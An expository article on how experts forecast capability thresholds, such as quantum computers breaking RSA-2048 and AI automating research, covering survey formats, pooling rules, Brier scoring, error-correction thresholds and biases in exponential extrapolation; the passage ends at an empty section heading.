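# Expert forecasts of capability thresholds when progress is non-linear

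## What experts are asked, and how their answers are scored

Expert elicitation is a set procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from specialists when data alone do not give the answer. One use is to estimate when a technology will first be able to do something important, such as break an encryption scheme or do a researcher's job. These estimates are especially hard when the quantity people can measure does not rise in proportion to the ability they care about. Quantum computing and artificial intelligence are the two main cases today.

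For *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, Mosca and Piani (2024) asked specialists about RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption that relies on the difficulty of factoring a 2048-bit number. One respondent put the odds of a quantum computer breaking it within ten years at "near-zero, and exactly zero within 5", then added, "But progress won't be linear." The respondent thought there might at some point be enough understanding and capability for progress to speed up very suddenly.

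Both halves of the comment can be true because they concern different things. The respondent cares about a practical capability, the power to break encryption. The survey ties this to a capability threshold, a stated level of performance that experts forecast a machine will first reach at some date. Here the threshold is factoring a 2048-bit number in less than 24 hours. (Specialists call a machine that can break widely used public-key encryption a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, or CRQC.) Since existing machines are far below that level, people follow a proxy metric, a measurable quantity they take as a sign of progress. A common proxy for quantum computers is the number of qubits. A physical qubit is one noisy hardware unit, and a logical qubit is a more reliable unit encoded in many physical ones. The requirement is the proxy value at which a machine crosses the threshold.

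The estimated number of qubits needed to break a cipher can change even when the hardware does not. *Quantum Advances Accelerate the Path to Q‑Day*, a trade-press article from Security MEA, reports that Craig Gidney's 2025 work cut the estimate for RSA-2048 from 20 million superconducting qubits to under one million. The requirement also depends on how the organisers word the threshold, because a smaller, slower machine could break the cipher but miss a 24-hour deadline. NESO, the operator of Britain's electricity system, reports an analysis in which an attacker might need about 3.5 times fewer qubits than the leading estimate by accepting a run about 40 times longer.

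In AI the usual proxies are benchmark scores, which are results on fixed sets of test problems. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) concedes that these are imperfect measures of capability but finds no other viable way to measure the speed of progress objectively. Another proxy is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known series. A proxy can stop registering progress before the capability arrives. By May 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes, METR's series contained only a few tasks that the leading models could not complete.

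### Four ways to put the question

In a fixed-year question, the organisers name a date and ask for the probability that the threshold will be crossed by then. Mosca and Piani asked how likely it was that someone would build a machine able to cross their threshold within 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years. An expert must combine hardware, algorithms, funding and unforeseen obstacles into one number, and must be able to tell a 1% chance from a 5% one. To make that distinction easier, the survey lets experts choose from ranges of probability, called likelihood bins, the middle one running from 30% to 70%. Experts can also express doubt that the threshold will ever be crossed. One respondent refused to go above 50% at any date, reasoning that in 20 to 25 years people would either have reached the goal or have understood what was preventing it.

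That respondent would have had trouble with a fixed-probability question, in which the organisers name a probability and ask by what date the milestone is that likely to have arrived. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers on topics including "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents had to estimate how many years it would take for the probability of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The format is based on the assumption that the probability will eventually reach each level. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the raw answers and found that the median at the 90% level was 50 years, while the mean was about 457,000 years because a few people had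 entered enormous numbers.

Fixed-year and fixed-probability questions sample the same curve of probability against time. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an earlier survey in the same series, calls them logically equivalent apart from the points they sample, but respondents answer them differently. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 34 years away among respondents given fixed years and 17 years away among those given fixed probabilities, and nobody knows which figure is better.

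A conditional question asks how likely a practical result is if the proxy has reached some value, so experts don't need a view on dates. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used Cybench, a set of hacking exercises that they ranked by how long the fastest human team had needed. They showed cybersecurity experts one exercise at a time and asked how likely a criminal group would be to succeed in creating malware with a language model's help if that exercise were the hardest the model could solve. The experts had a starting figure of 25% for a group without the model, and were to assume that the group could use the model's abilities. Experts need a sound idea of how the proxy relates to the capability, and must often get it by imagining a system that does not exist yet and guessing what else it could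 do from one thing it can do.

The requirement question reverses this, with experts estimating what value of the proxy would be enough. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a threshold called the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, lowered his requirement in early 2026 from an 80% time horizon of three years to one year, because a new model had impressed him. An expert who gives such a number assumes that one proxy is sufficient and that it still means the same thing at values far above any yet measured.

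People usually want a capability requirement so that they can estimate a date, which also takes a growth rate. A researcher at a leading AI company, quoted in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), singled out a 50% time horizon of 40 hours as a level to watch and guessed that it was perhaps five doublings away. At the researcher's assumed rate of four months per doubling, that makes 20 months. At the same rate, Kokotajlo's cut in the requirement from three years to one removes log₂3, or about 1.6, doublings, which is a little over six months. So even a threefold error in the requirement changes the date only modestly if growth is steady and fast. The growth assumption can change it far more. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one parameter of the AI Futures Project's model, which governs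 whether successive doublings get easier, could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

### Combining the answers

Suppose five experts answer a fixed-year question with 1%, 2%, 5%, 40% and 80%. These figures are invented, but real estimates can vary this widely. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), twelve coauthors estimated the agent's chance of full success before the experiment, and their answers ranged from 10% or less to 95%.

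The mean of the five is 25.6%, and the median, the middle answer, is 5%. A third rule averages the natural logarithms of the odds, where odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence. The five experts' odds are 1:99, 1:49, 1:19, 2:3 and 4:1. Their logarithms are −4.60, −3.89, −2.94, −0.41 and 1.39, which average −2.09, and this converts back to a probability of 11.0%. The panel's forecast is therefore about one in four, one in twenty or one in nine, depending on which rule is used, and the experts never see that choice.

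Each rule is sensitive to different changes in the answers. If the first expert goes from 1% to 0.1%, the mean barely changes (25.4%) and the median stays the same, but the log-odds result falls to 7.2%. If the third expert goes from 5% to 30%, the median rises by 25 points and the mean by five. If anyone answers 0%, the log odds are infinite and cannot be averaged meaningfully. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) follows a convention of returning 0 in that case unless someone else has answered 100%, so a single expert who is certain overrides all the others. Adamczewski could not use log odds on the AI survey because, at nearly every date, the curves he had for many respondents were at 0 or 1. He chose the median, with very low confidence that it was better than the mean that Grace and colleagues had used. He also found that the median is below the mean at early dates and above it at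 later ones. A lopsided panel produces this pattern because a few high answers pull the mean up while most members think an event unlikely, and a few low answers pull it down once most think it likely.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) argue in *Every pooling rule has its world* that the correct pooling rule depends on why the sources differ. If the reports describe alternative cases, only one of which holds, the right rule is the mean, weighted by how probable each case is. If each report rests on separate evidence about the same case and all started from the same prior, the odds should multiply. For example, two experts who began at 50% and each reached 70% on independent grounds would together justify 84%. Averaging log odds is exact in some other situations, such as when both sources merely repeat the same evidence.

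Experts who disagree about distant thresholds seem to differ more in how they interpret evidence than in what evidence they have. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Language models drafted this RAND report, and researchers checked and revised it. An expert who says 1% and another who says 80% probably have different pictures of how the field works rather than complementary pieces of evidence, and at most one picture is close to right. That favours taking the mean of their forecasts, provided that someone can defend giving the pictures equal weight. When experts do have separate information, the average of well-calibrated forecasts is too close to 50%, as *Combining Probability Forecasts and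 Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) explains.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a forecaster gives 80%, about eight in ten should occur. Calibration is a property of many forecasts together, and it does not by itself make them useful. If five of ten questions turn out yes, a forecaster who said 50% for every question is perfectly calibrated but has given no indication of which five were more likely.

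The Brier score reflects the difference. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and lower is better. The forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. A second forecaster says 80% on five of the questions, of which four come true, and 20% on the other five, of which one does. This forecaster is just as well calibrated and scores 0.16. A third sorts the questions in the same way but says 99% and 1%. Eight of these answers are nearly perfect, but the other two are almost as wrong as possible, so the score is 0.196, worse than the second forecaster's.

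The same arithmetic applies to the panel of five, for either outcome:

| Forecast | Probability | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 25.6% | 0.554 | 0.066 |
| Mean of log odds | 11.0% | 0.792 | 0.012 |
| Median | 5% | 0.903 | 0.003 |
| Average of the five experts' own scores | – | 0.649 | 0.161 |

The mean beats the experts' average score in both columns. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains that squared error is a convex function, so the score of an averaged forecast can never be worse than the average of the scores. The other two rules don't guarantee this, and here both do worse than the average expert if the event happens. The choice of rule matters little on everyday questions. *ForecastBench* (2024), which combined the forecasts of three language models, found Brier scores of 0.197 for the median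 and 0.194 for the log-odds rule, a difference well within the margin of error. The rules give more distinct results when a panel splits the way these five experts did.

### When there is no outcome yet

Nobody can yet fill in the right column of that table for a CRQC, because none exists and the deadline has not passed. If two years of a ten-year forecast pass without one, an expert who said 80% may have expected it in year eight. Even a missed deadline would not prove that expert poorly calibrated, since one in five of a calibrated forecaster's 80% forecasts should fail. If no CRQC existed by the deadline, the expert who said 1% would have given that outcome a probability of 99% and the expert who said 80% would have given it 20%, so the evidence would favour the first by about five to one. It would barely distinguish an expert who said 1% from one who said 5% (99% against 95%). Distinguishing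 those two would take about a hundred comparable questions, which should yield about one event if the first is right and about five if the second is, but the first machine to break RSA-2048 is a single event.

Organisers have tried asking questions whose answers can later be checked. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists forecast a proxy for capability, the longest 80% time horizon that any system would reach by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Such forecasts can be scored soon, but only for their accuracy about the proxy. The institute has also asked panellists what share of the panel will say, by 2030, that the world best matches a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average expert's answer was 23%. The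 institute first presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress and reworded it after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025). This forecast can also be scored, but against the panel's later opinion rather than a direct measure of AI progress.

One has to infer the reliability of a threshold forecast from how people do on other questions. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research institute Epoch AI, compares respondents' forecasts of benchmark scores one year ahead with the actual scores. The median forecast was mostly close on benchmarks related to AI research. Half of the respondents also expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and nine in ten expected it by 2040. Their accuracy on benchmarks is some reason to think they understand the field, but a much weaker reason to believe these dates, because someone can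 be right about next year's scores and wrong about what score a machine needs before it can do every job. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting.

Several kinds of evidence can partly make up for the missing outcomes. Theory can show under what conditions a capability changes suddenly while its proxy grows steadily, and so where a straight extrapolation will mislead. In experiments, organisers can vary the wording or procedure to see how much the answers change. They can also include seed questions, whose answers they know or will soon know, and score each expert on those. Old forecasts of technologies that have since arrived, or failed to, can be checked against real outcomes, though those fields may not resemble the present ones. Surveys that repeat a question every year show whether the experts' predicted dates stay the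 same or move later. Resolved forecasts of AI benchmarks allow a direct comparison between specialists and superforecasters, people chosen for their high accuracy in earlier tournaments. Requirements that experts named in advance can be tested once a system meets them. Researchers can also test the link from proxy to capability by giving people an AI system and measuring the uplift, which is how much better they do with it than without it.

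## Why steady progress can produce a sudden capability

A proxy can improve at the same rate for years while the capability stays at zero, and then the capability can arrive within a year or two. One cause is that noisy components must reach a certain quality before anyone can build a reliable machine from them. Another is that a long task fails unless nearly every step succeeds. The requirement can also fall while the hardware improves, because researchers find more efficient methods. The simple mathematics behind each of these affects how wide a forecast of a date should be.

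### The error-correction threshold

Quantum computers run on basic operations called gates. On the best machines, a gate acting on two qubits fails about once in a thousand times, but breaking RSA-2048 takes billions of operations. Engineers plan to correct the errors by spreading each logical qubit over many physical ones and repeatedly checking whether neighbouring qubits are still consistent. The usual scheme, the surface code, needs only a flat grid in which each qubit interacts with its neighbours. The size of a code is its distance, d, and a surface-code patch of distance d uses 2d² − 1 physical qubits to hold one logical qubit (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026, *The Pinnacle Architecture*).

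A standard approximation for the error rate of the logical qubit is:

logical error ≈ A × (p / p_th)^((d+1)/2)

Here p is the physical error rate, p_th is the threshold and A is a constant. The exponent is the smallest number of physical errors that can cause a logical error if they fall in a line. Raising the distance by two adds one to the exponent, which multiplies the logical error rate by p/p_th. Each such increase halves the logical error rate if p is half the threshold, but doubles it if p is twice the threshold, because the extra qubits then introduce more errors than the code can remove.

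Suppose that A is 0.1, the threshold is 1% and the computation needs a logical error rate of 10⁻¹². The formula then gives these sizes:

| Physical error rate | Distance needed | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Logical qubits from a million physical ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | no size is enough | – | 0 |
| 0.9% | 481 | about 463,000 | 2 |
| 0.5% | 73 | about 10,700 | 93 |
| 0.2% | 31 | about 1,900 | 520 |
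| 0.1% | 21 | about 880 | 1,135 |

Cutting the error rate from 4% to 2% and then to 1% produces no gain in the last column. A ninefold improvement, from 0.9% to 0.1%, then multiplies the number of logical qubits by more than 500. A further tenfold improvement, to 0.01%, multiplies it by less than four. The formula is only approximate close to the threshold, but the jump there does not depend on its details.

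The number of physical qubits can be misleading for the same reason. Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, collected data on existing machines and tentatively concluded that those with more qubits tended to have higher error rates. On the table's assumptions, two million physical qubits with an error rate of 0.4% make 330 logical qubits, which is fewer than one million make at 0.2%. Sevilla and Riedel therefore combined the two measures into an index of logical qubits and set the requirement for breaking RSA-2048 at 4,100. With their stricter target for the logical error, 4,100 logical qubits require about 16 million physical qubits at an error rate of 0.1% and about 190 million at 0.5%.

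Hardware has improved fairly steadily by this measure. In the talk *Quantum Computing* (2024), Scott Aaronson, a quantum-computing researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, recalls that when he entered the field in the late 1990s, a two-qubit gate that worked half the time was enough for a paper in a leading journal. The success rate later rose to 90%, 95%, 99% and, by 2024, 99.9%. He also describes a Google experiment with a distance-7 code, in which about 100 physical qubits held one logical qubit that lasted perhaps twice as long as the physical ones. Larger codes lasted longer than smaller ones, as the formula predicts for a machine whose error rate is below the threshold.

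However, gates on large chips typically have higher error rates than the best gates. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (Nasir and Ahmad, 2026) puts the median error rate of large superconducting devices at about 0.4%, four times the 0.1% that most estimates for RSA-2048 assume. Going by the table, such a device would need about 6,000 physical qubits for each logical one.

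### Are small factoring records a sign of progress?

Many outsiders judge quantum computers by the largest number they have factored with Shor's algorithm, the quantum method that threatens RSA. That record is 15, or 21 by a looser standard, and has barely changed in two decades.

Aaronson (2026), in *Before we start on quantum*, compares this to dismissing the Manhattan Project in 1944 because it had not yet produced even a tiny nuclear explosion. A bomb needs a critical mass of uranium or plutonium, so there is no miniature version to test first. In the comments under *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, he suggests that an informed observer in 1943 would instead have asked questions such as how much material the project had made and how much its scientists thought a bomb needed. For quantum computers, the equivalent questions are about the reliability of two-qubit gates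 and the threshold and overhead of error correction. He adds that people have factored six- and seven-digit numbers on quantum annealers, a different kind of device, but that this is uninteresting because the method does not scale.

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) estimates that a quantum computer needs 742 logical qubits and 1.1 billion Toffoli gates, the operations that dominate the running time, to factor a 1,024-bit number. A 2,048-bit number is roughly the square of a 1,024-bit one, but factoring it takes only about twice as many logical qubits (1,399) and six times as many gates (6.5 billion). So once error correction works, each doubling of the machine roughly squares the number it can factor, and a record that had stood at 21 for decades could reach hundreds of digits within a few doublings.

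One sceptic replying under the same post cited work by Gutmann and Neuhaus showing that a 1981 home computer can match every published quantum factoring record, and added that even the factoring of 21 had relied on knowing the answer beforehand. Another calculated that each successive composite number had taken the field about five years, and offered to bet that no quantum computer would have factored 100 by 2426. That extrapolation is the mistake Aaronson describes, but the same commenter also made a stronger point, that an argument about what will happen once error correction works matters little if it never works. If a theory predicts no visible result until late in the process, the lack of early results is not evidence against it, and outsiders cannot tell a sound programme from a failed one.

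Aaronson answered by asking which step would fail between today's machines, with hundreds of qubits and gates that work 99.9% of the time, and full error correction on a few thousand qubits. That puts the burden of proof on the sceptic, who may reasonably think it belongs with the builders. A better reply is that intermediate tests exist, although the size of the numbers factored isn't one of them. One test is whether enlarging the code reduces the logical error, as it must below the threshold, and Google's experiment could have shown that it didn't. The mathematician Gil Kalai has argued that the theory of error correction makes unjustified assumptions about noise, and these can be tested too. Aaronson points out that in experiments with random circuits, reliability fell with the number of qubits just as it would if errors in different gates were independent, as the theory assumes.

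Both sides could accept a factoring test. In November 2025 Aaronson called it a "live possibility" that someone would run Shor's algorithm with full error correction before the next US presidential election, and said that factoring 15 would count. He expects "smooth sailing" to larger numbers afterwards. If a machine passed that milestone but machines could still factor only small numbers years later, that would be strong evidence against his account.

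### Tasks with many steps

Suppose a task has 20 steps, each step succeeds independently with the same probability, and one failure ruins the result. The chance of completing the task is the per-step probability raised to the 20th power. Per-step success of 90% gives about a 12% chance of completing the task, 95% gives 36%, and 99% gives 82%, so a nine-point improvement per step raises the chance of completion by about 70 points.

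One can also fix the success rate and measure how long a task the system can complete. The number of steps it completes half the time is about 0.69 divided by the per-step failure rate, or about 7 steps at 90% per-step accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Improving from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but it makes feasible tasks ten times longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) make this argument about language models in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. This is one reason to measure AI systems by time horizon instead of single-step accuracy.

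Shor's algorithm is an extreme case. In Gidney's design, one run must keep up to 1,600 logical qubits free of errors for 12 hours, with a round of checks every microsecond, which gives 6.9 × 10¹³ opportunities for a logical error. About 93% of runs finish without one if the logical error rate is 10⁻¹⁵, half do at 10⁻¹⁴, and one in a thousand does at 10⁻¹³. By the formula for the surface code, with a physical error rate of 0.1%, going from 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻¹⁵ takes 38% more physical qubits per logical qubit, so that increase is enough to turn a machine that almost always fails into one that almost always succeeds.

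Recovering from errors makes a system much more likely to finish a long task. Suppose a system succeeds at 90% of steps, detects every failure and gets one retry with the same odds. Its success rate per step rises to 99%, and it finishes the 20-step task 82% of the time rather than 12%. If it detects only half its failures, it finishes 32% of the time. An AI system could therefore improve suddenly at long tasks by learning to check its work, even if its first attempts at each step got no better. A benchmark that scores only first attempts would not show the change.

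Retrying a step helps only if the first failure was bad luck, because a system that doesn't know how to do the step will fail again. Averages across tasks can also mislead. If a system never fails on half of its tasks and succeeds at 80% of the steps in the other half, its average per step is 90%, but it completes about 51% of the 20-step tasks. That is about four times the rate expected if every step had a 90% chance of success. Errors can also lead to more errors. Sinha and colleagues gave language models the plan and all the knowledge needed for a long task, and accuracy per step still fell as the task went on. The models made more mistakes when their input included their earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, although it was less severe in models that reasoned before answering.

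### The debate over emergent abilities

The same arithmetic was central to a debate about language models in 2022 and 2023. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In the paper's examples, which included multi-digit arithmetic, performance stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply.

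Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the steepness came largely from how answers were scored. Suppose an answer has five digits and earns credit only if all five are right. As accuracy per digit goes from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the curves became smooth. Larger test sets also showed that small models were already doing slightly better than chance.

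This settles less for a forecaster than the title suggests. A smooth quantity may underlie the jump, and finding it in advance would be valuable. But the harsh score is often the one that matters in practice. An invoice with one wrong digit is still wrong, and an attacker who recovers most of a calculation that depends on every bit may have nothing. To predict when the practical capability will arrive, a forecaster still has to work out where on the smooth curve the results become useful.

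Later work suggests that task performance is harder to predict from scale than simple accounts imply. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data on how task performance changes as models grow. They found that a simple, predictable trend fitted only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could alter the pattern completely. A smooth trend on one task is therefore weak evidence that another task will have one.

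### A requirement that keeps falling

The estimated number of physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048 has fallen about as dramatically as any measure of the hardware has risen, though this section has so far treated the requirement as fixed. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) lists a 2012 estimate of a billion physical qubits and reduces the figure to 20 million. Later estimates are lower still, but they do not all describe the same kind of machine. For instance, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, 2026) assumes qubits whose design suppresses one of the two main kinds of error.

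| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Main assumptions | Qubits × days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | flat grid, 0.1% error, 1-microsecond cycle | 5.9 million |
| Gidney, 2025 | under 1 million | under a week | the same | about 4.5 million |
| Webster and colleagues, 2026 | under 100,000 | about a month | same error rate and cycle, but links between distant qubits | about 3 million |
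| Pappalardo, 2026 | about 23,000 | 3.14 days | cat qubits, 0.05% phase-flip error, no bit-flips | about 0.07 million |

Gidney kept the physical assumptions of 2019 and changed the method. For years the best algorithms had needed at least 1.5 logical qubits for every bit of the number, and researchers widely assumed that one per bit was the minimum. Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher got below one per bit in 2024 by doing the arithmetic approximately and in small pieces, but their version needed about a thousand times as many gates. Gidney cut that gate count by more than a hundredfold. He also stored idle logical qubits more densely, using 430 physical qubits for each instead of 1,352, and used less space to prepare the special states that Toffoli gates consume.

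Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the assumptions about hardware. Nine months later Webster and colleagues got below 100,000 qubits by changing one of those assumptions. Their codes pack many logical qubits into a block, which requires connections between qubits that are not neighbours. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, object that each qubit would need ten connections in a layout that cannot lie flat, and that the codes lack efficient decoders and extensive simulations. They think a larger machine with simpler hardware requirements is probably easier to build. They are not neutral, because Gidney is a coauthor and most of the team works at Google, which builds the simpler kind of machine, but the missing simulations are a real gap.

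Between 2019 and the estimate by Webster and colleagues, the number of qubits fell 200-fold, but the product of qubits and days, shown in the table's last column, only halved. Much of the saving came from letting a smaller machine run for longer. Only the oldest of these four designs would meet the 24-hour deadline in Mosca and Piani's survey. Pappalardo has a version that takes 1.25 hours, but it needs about 611,000 cat qubits.

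An estimate in the spring of 2026 lowered the qubit count further by accepting a longer running time. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) describes machines made of individual atoms, which can be moved next to one another but operate slowly. With 10,000 qubits, such a machine could run the algorithm at a scale relevant to cryptography. With 26,000, breaking P-256, a common elliptic-curve scheme, might take a few days, and RSA-2048 would take ten to a hundred times as long. A commenter on Aaronson's post passed on a calculation that the version for RSA-2048 with the fewest qubits would run for about 117 years. A forecaster who took 10,000 qubits as the new requirement for a 24-hour attack would therefore be badly wrong.

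### From growth rates to a date

Suppose the proxy has the value M₀ today and doubles every T years, so that after t years it is M₀ × 2^(t/T). It reaches a fixed requirement R when those are equal, which gives:

wait = T × log₂(R / M₀)

A tenfold error in R adds or subtracts about 3.3 doublings (log₂10). The resulting error in time depends on the doubling time, T. It is about 13 months if T is four months, which is roughly the recent pace of AI time horizons, and 6.6 years if T is two years.

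If the requirement also halves every S years, the machine and the requirement approach each other. Setting M₀ × 2^(t/T) equal to R × 2^(−t/S) gives:

wait = log₂(R / M₀) / (1/T + 1/S)

Published estimates of the number of qubits required fell from a billion in 2012 to a million in 2025 on comparable hardware assumptions. That is ten halvings in 13 years, so S, the time the requirement takes to halve, is roughly 1.3 years. Suppose, for illustration, that today's best machine has 1,000 sufficiently good qubits and that this number doubles every two years. If the requirement stays at a million, the machines will take 20 years to meet it. If it keeps halving every 1.3 years, they will take just under eight.

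The eight-year answer implies that the requirement would by then have dropped to about 15,000 physical qubits. Gidney's algorithm uses about 1,400 logical qubits at its peak, which would leave about 11 physical qubits for each, far fewer than a surface code needs at current error rates. The decline must stop somewhere because, as Aaronson notes, a machine needs at least enough qubits to write down the key. He thinks the estimates for elliptic curves are now within a factor of 100 of the minimum. If the requirement for RSA-2048 stopped falling at 100,000 physical qubits, the wait in the example would be 13 years.

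So a single hardware trend yields eight, 13 or 20 years, depending on the assumptions about future algorithms. The growth rate is also uncertain. If the doubling time could be anywhere from 18 months to three years, the range widens to between about seven years, with fast growth and a falling requirement, and 30 years, with slow growth and a fixed one. None of these inputs is extreme, and the range still leaves out the possibility that growth stalls. An expert who gives a five-year range for such an event is claiming to know the growth rate and the future of algorithms far better than the published evidence supports.

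Forecasts that model the two trends separately are only as good as the assumptions about each. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (Grover, Haile and colleagues, 2026) uses one exponential for hardware and another for software improvements sped up by AI. Its scenarios reach a 50% risk to RSA between 2030 and 2032, which is a narrow range given so many uncertain inputs. All its authors have ties to a company that sells quantum-resistant products. Sevilla and Riedel extrapolated hardware progress but held the requirement at 4,100 logical qubits. They put the chance of a machine that could factor RSA-2048 before 2039 at under 5%, and called their assumptions generally optimistic. Gidney's later design needs about a third as many logical qubits, so their assumption about the requirement was pessimistic.

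Forecasters also differ on how much a new estimate should change their forecasts. Anyone who held the requirement fixed and assumed two-year doublings should have brought the date forward by 6.6 years when Webster and colleagues announced a tenfold cut. Aaronson, in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, guessed a few months but said he did not know. He had already assumed that better codes would reduce the number, and he worried that these codes would be harder to build. Both are good reasons for a small change. In the formula with two rates, even an unexpected tenfold cut brings the date forward by only 2.6 years, and an expected cut does not change it.

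The number of physical qubits required is uncertain even for a fixed algorithm. Nasir and Ahmad replaced the 2019 method's assumed error rate of 0.1% with the spread of rates that laboratories have measured. The resulting 90% interval for RSA-2048 runs from 29 million to 1.2 billion physical qubits, a factor of 41, or 5.4 doublings. At two years per doubling, that is almost 11 years. The interval probably overstates the uncertainty about the machine that will eventually factor RSA-2048, since nobody would build one with a hundred million qubits before improving the gates. Error rates in 2024 and 2025 were already lower than projected from earlier data.

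As a machine nears the threshold, uncertainty about the growth rate adds less error to the forecast because fewer doublings remain, but the error from uncertainty about the requirement does not shrink in this way. Suppose the best estimate puts a machine one doubling short, with two years per doubling, but the requirement could be three times higher or lower. The threshold may then be five years off, or the machine may already be past it. Forecasters may also lose access to estimates of the requirement when they most need them. Babbush and colleagues estimated that fewer than half a million physical qubits could break the elliptic-curve scheme that protects Bitcoin, but they withheld the circuits and published a cryptographic proof that they exist instead. A few months earlier, Aaronson had warned that researchers would at some point stop publishing such estimates, and that they might already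 have stopped.

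## Experiments on wording and procedure

Anyone who forecasts a date from a growth rate has to extend an exponential curve, and people do this badly by intuition. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed participants a series such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, presented as a pollution index for five successive years, and asked for its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. Often two-thirds of the participants gave less than a tenth of the correct value. Someone who keeps adding the last increase, 93 a year, gets 613, which is under 3% of the correct value.

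Faster growth made the underestimate worse. Explaining exponential growth to the participants beforehand didn't help, and those who dealt with growth processes every day did no better. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) found that giving people more data points didn't help either, as they reported in *Extrapolation of Exponential Time Series Is Not Enhanced by Having More Data Points*. In *Inverse Statistics and Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) found smaller errors when the quantity was inverted, so that people extended a falling series, such as land per person, instead of a rising one, such as people per unit of land.

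In *Analyzing the Misperception of Exponential Growth in Graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) had 521 people extend trends in scatterplots. Participants extended linear trends accurately but underestimated noisy exponential ones, apparently because they sometimes mistook them for quadratic curves. The bias was smaller on a logarithmic scale, which turns exponential growth into a straight line, and among people who knew more mathematics.

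A logarithmic scale helps only readers who understand it. In *The Scale of COVID-19 Graphs Affects Understanding, Attitudes, and Policy Preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed members of the public a chart of COVID-19 deaths with either a linear or a logarithmic scale. About 84% of those who saw the linear scale answered a basic question correctly, compared with 41% of those who saw the logarithmic scale, who also made worse predictions.

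### Do specialists make the same mistake?

Epidemiologists and statisticians work with growth curves professionally, and many of them made forecasts early in the Covid pandemic. *How Well Did Experts and Laypeople Forecast the Size of the COVID-19 Pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports a survey from April 2020 in which 140 British experts and 2,086 other people predicted four figures for the end of the year, with a range for each that they thought 75% likely to contain the answer. The experts were more accurate than even the most numerate quarter of the public, but they still substantially underestimated the pandemic. On average, their ranges contained 1.8 of the four answers, when they should have contained three. Some of that error probably came from policy and later waves of infection, which no extrapolation would have captured.

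Purely linear extrapolation could produce a very large error in AI forecasts, if anyone relied on it. One researcher estimated that a time horizon of 40 hours was five doublings, or 20 months, away. If the researcher had instead assumed that the horizon would grow every four months by the same number of hours as in the last four, the estimate would have been more than 20 years.

Few specialists would do that, because they talk in doubling times and plot on logarithmic axes. The bias is more likely to affect them when they have no explicit trend to work from, or when a calculation gives a date so early that they adjust it by feel. The AI experts whose forecast for the end of 2026 was barely above a time horizon that METR had already published may have underestimated growth, or may not have seen the new measurement. The laboratory experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, and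 they provide no correction factor that an organiser could apply to a specialist's answer.

### The wording of the surveys of AI researchers

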